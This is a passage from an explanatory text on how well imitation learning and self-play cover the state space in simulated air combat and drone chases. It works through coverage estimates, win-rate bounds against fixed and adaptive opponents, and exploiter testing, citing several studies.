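A rough calculation shows why demonstrations cover few of the possible states in air combat. Suppose ten variables describe the state of a fight, such as the distance between the aircraft and their speeds and angles. Dividing each variable into ten bins gives 10 billion cells. Recording 1,000 hours of fights at ten samples per second gives 36 million samples. Even if every sample fell in a different cell, the recordings would reach only 0.36% of the cells. The real share would be lower, because an aircraft's state changes little in a tenth of a second, so successive samples often fall in the same cell.

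But this estimate may be far too pessimistic. Many cells are physically impossible, since an aircraft can't combine every speed with every rate of turn. Others are irrelevant because neither side would have a reason to enter them. Neural networks also interpolate, so a policy may act well in an empty cell if it has learned from similar states.

The share of the input space covered by training data was a very poor predictor of success for Li and colleagues' clone, which had 13 inputs. Two of them, the lock and missile indicators, are on or off, and splitting the other 11 into ten bins each gives 400 billion cells. The 30,000 training samples could reach at most 0.0000075% of these cells, yet the clone hit the straight-flying opponent every time.

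The estimate also depends heavily on how many variables matter. If five were enough to describe the relevant differences between fights, there would be only 100,000 cells, and the same 1,000 hours would provide an average of 360 samples per cell, which looks like generous coverage rather than almost none.

Some cells could be empty even with an average of 360 per cell. Skilled pilots avoid bad positions, so those positions may be rare in the recordings even though an opponent can force the learner into them. The concentrability coefficient depends on the largest gap between the recordings and deployment, so one poorly covered region can matter more than thousands of well-covered ones.

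Interpolation works best when the right action changes gradually from one state to the next, and it can fail where pilots in nearly identical positions sometimes turned left and sometimes right.

### Fixed opponents and opponents that adapt

Engineers can check coverage much more directly when they know which opponents the policy will face. They can run the policy against each one, record the states it reaches, and measure how far these are from the nearest demonstrations. If an expert is available to give the right actions in those states, engineers can also calculate the policy's error there. They don't need the theory for the final result, because they can measure the policy's win rate.

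Tests against a fixed list even provide a limited kind of guarantee. Write J(ν_k) for the policy's win rate against opponent k, and suppose that each fight uses one opponent from the list, drawn with probability w_k. The overall win rate is then

Σ_k w_k J(ν_k) ≥ min_k J(ν_k)

The lowest individual win rate is therefore a minimum for every such mixture, apart from sampling error. For example, if a policy wins all 300 independent fights against an opponent, we can be 95% confident that it would lose no more than about 1% of further fights against that opponent.

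This guarantee no longer holds if an opponent can change its behaviour during a fight. An aircraft that flies straight and then starts to circle may create combinations of distance, speed and angle that neither script produces alone. Li and colleagues' results against the separate scripts therefore don't give a minimum level of performance against an opponent that switches between them, even though each behaviour is familiar.

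A high average win rate against a mix of enemy policies doesn't guarantee a high win rate against each one. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train agents that fly simulated fighter aircraft. The agents won 80% of ten-against-ten battles in which the enemies used an attacking policy 40% of the time, a positioning policy 40% and a defensive policy 20%. If every enemy in a battle had used the same policy, agents that always beat the first two policies and always lost to the third would also have won 80% of battles.

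Human pilots are harder to test against because they learn between fights, and sometimes during them. Selmonaj and colleagues connected their agents to VR-Forces, a military simulator in which people can fly with or against them. They report no results against people, but plan to record the sessions and use them for imitation learning. Such recordings could add training data where it is most needed, because the agents' behaviour would partly determine which states the pilots encounter. The data would still be specific to those agents, and a new opponent might lead to different states.

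Self-play provides opponents that change during training. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgilePE* that policies trained against scripted opponents usually cope badly with new tactics. They trained policies for small drones to chase and evade each other, using pools of earlier versions as opponents, and then flew the policies on real drones without further training. The drones could see each other only within a limited field of view, which is more realistic than the perfect information in AlphaDogfight. However, training against past versions doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance against new opponents. All of Angliss and colleagues' best Pokémon agents, including some trained against such pools, lost to opponents trained specifically to beat them.

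Neither Li and colleagues nor Selmonaj and colleagues tested their finished policies against an exploiter, an opponent trained to find a policy's weaknesses. Claims about coverage are most likely to fail in this test, because the best reply to the learned policy determines which states matter. Engineers could train an exploiter and ask pilots to demonstrate what to do in the states it uses. They would have to repeat the test after retraining the policy, because a new exploiter might still succeed, as happened with KataGo.

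An exploiter test for an imitation policy should also include the expert. Li and colleagues' expert followed simple rules, so an opponent might learn to beat even a perfect clone of it. Engineers could train one exploiter against the clone and another against the expert, using the same amount of computation for each. If only the clone lost heavily, the likely cause would be imitation errors or missing data. If both lost heavily, better coverage of the same expert's behaviour would be unlikely to help.
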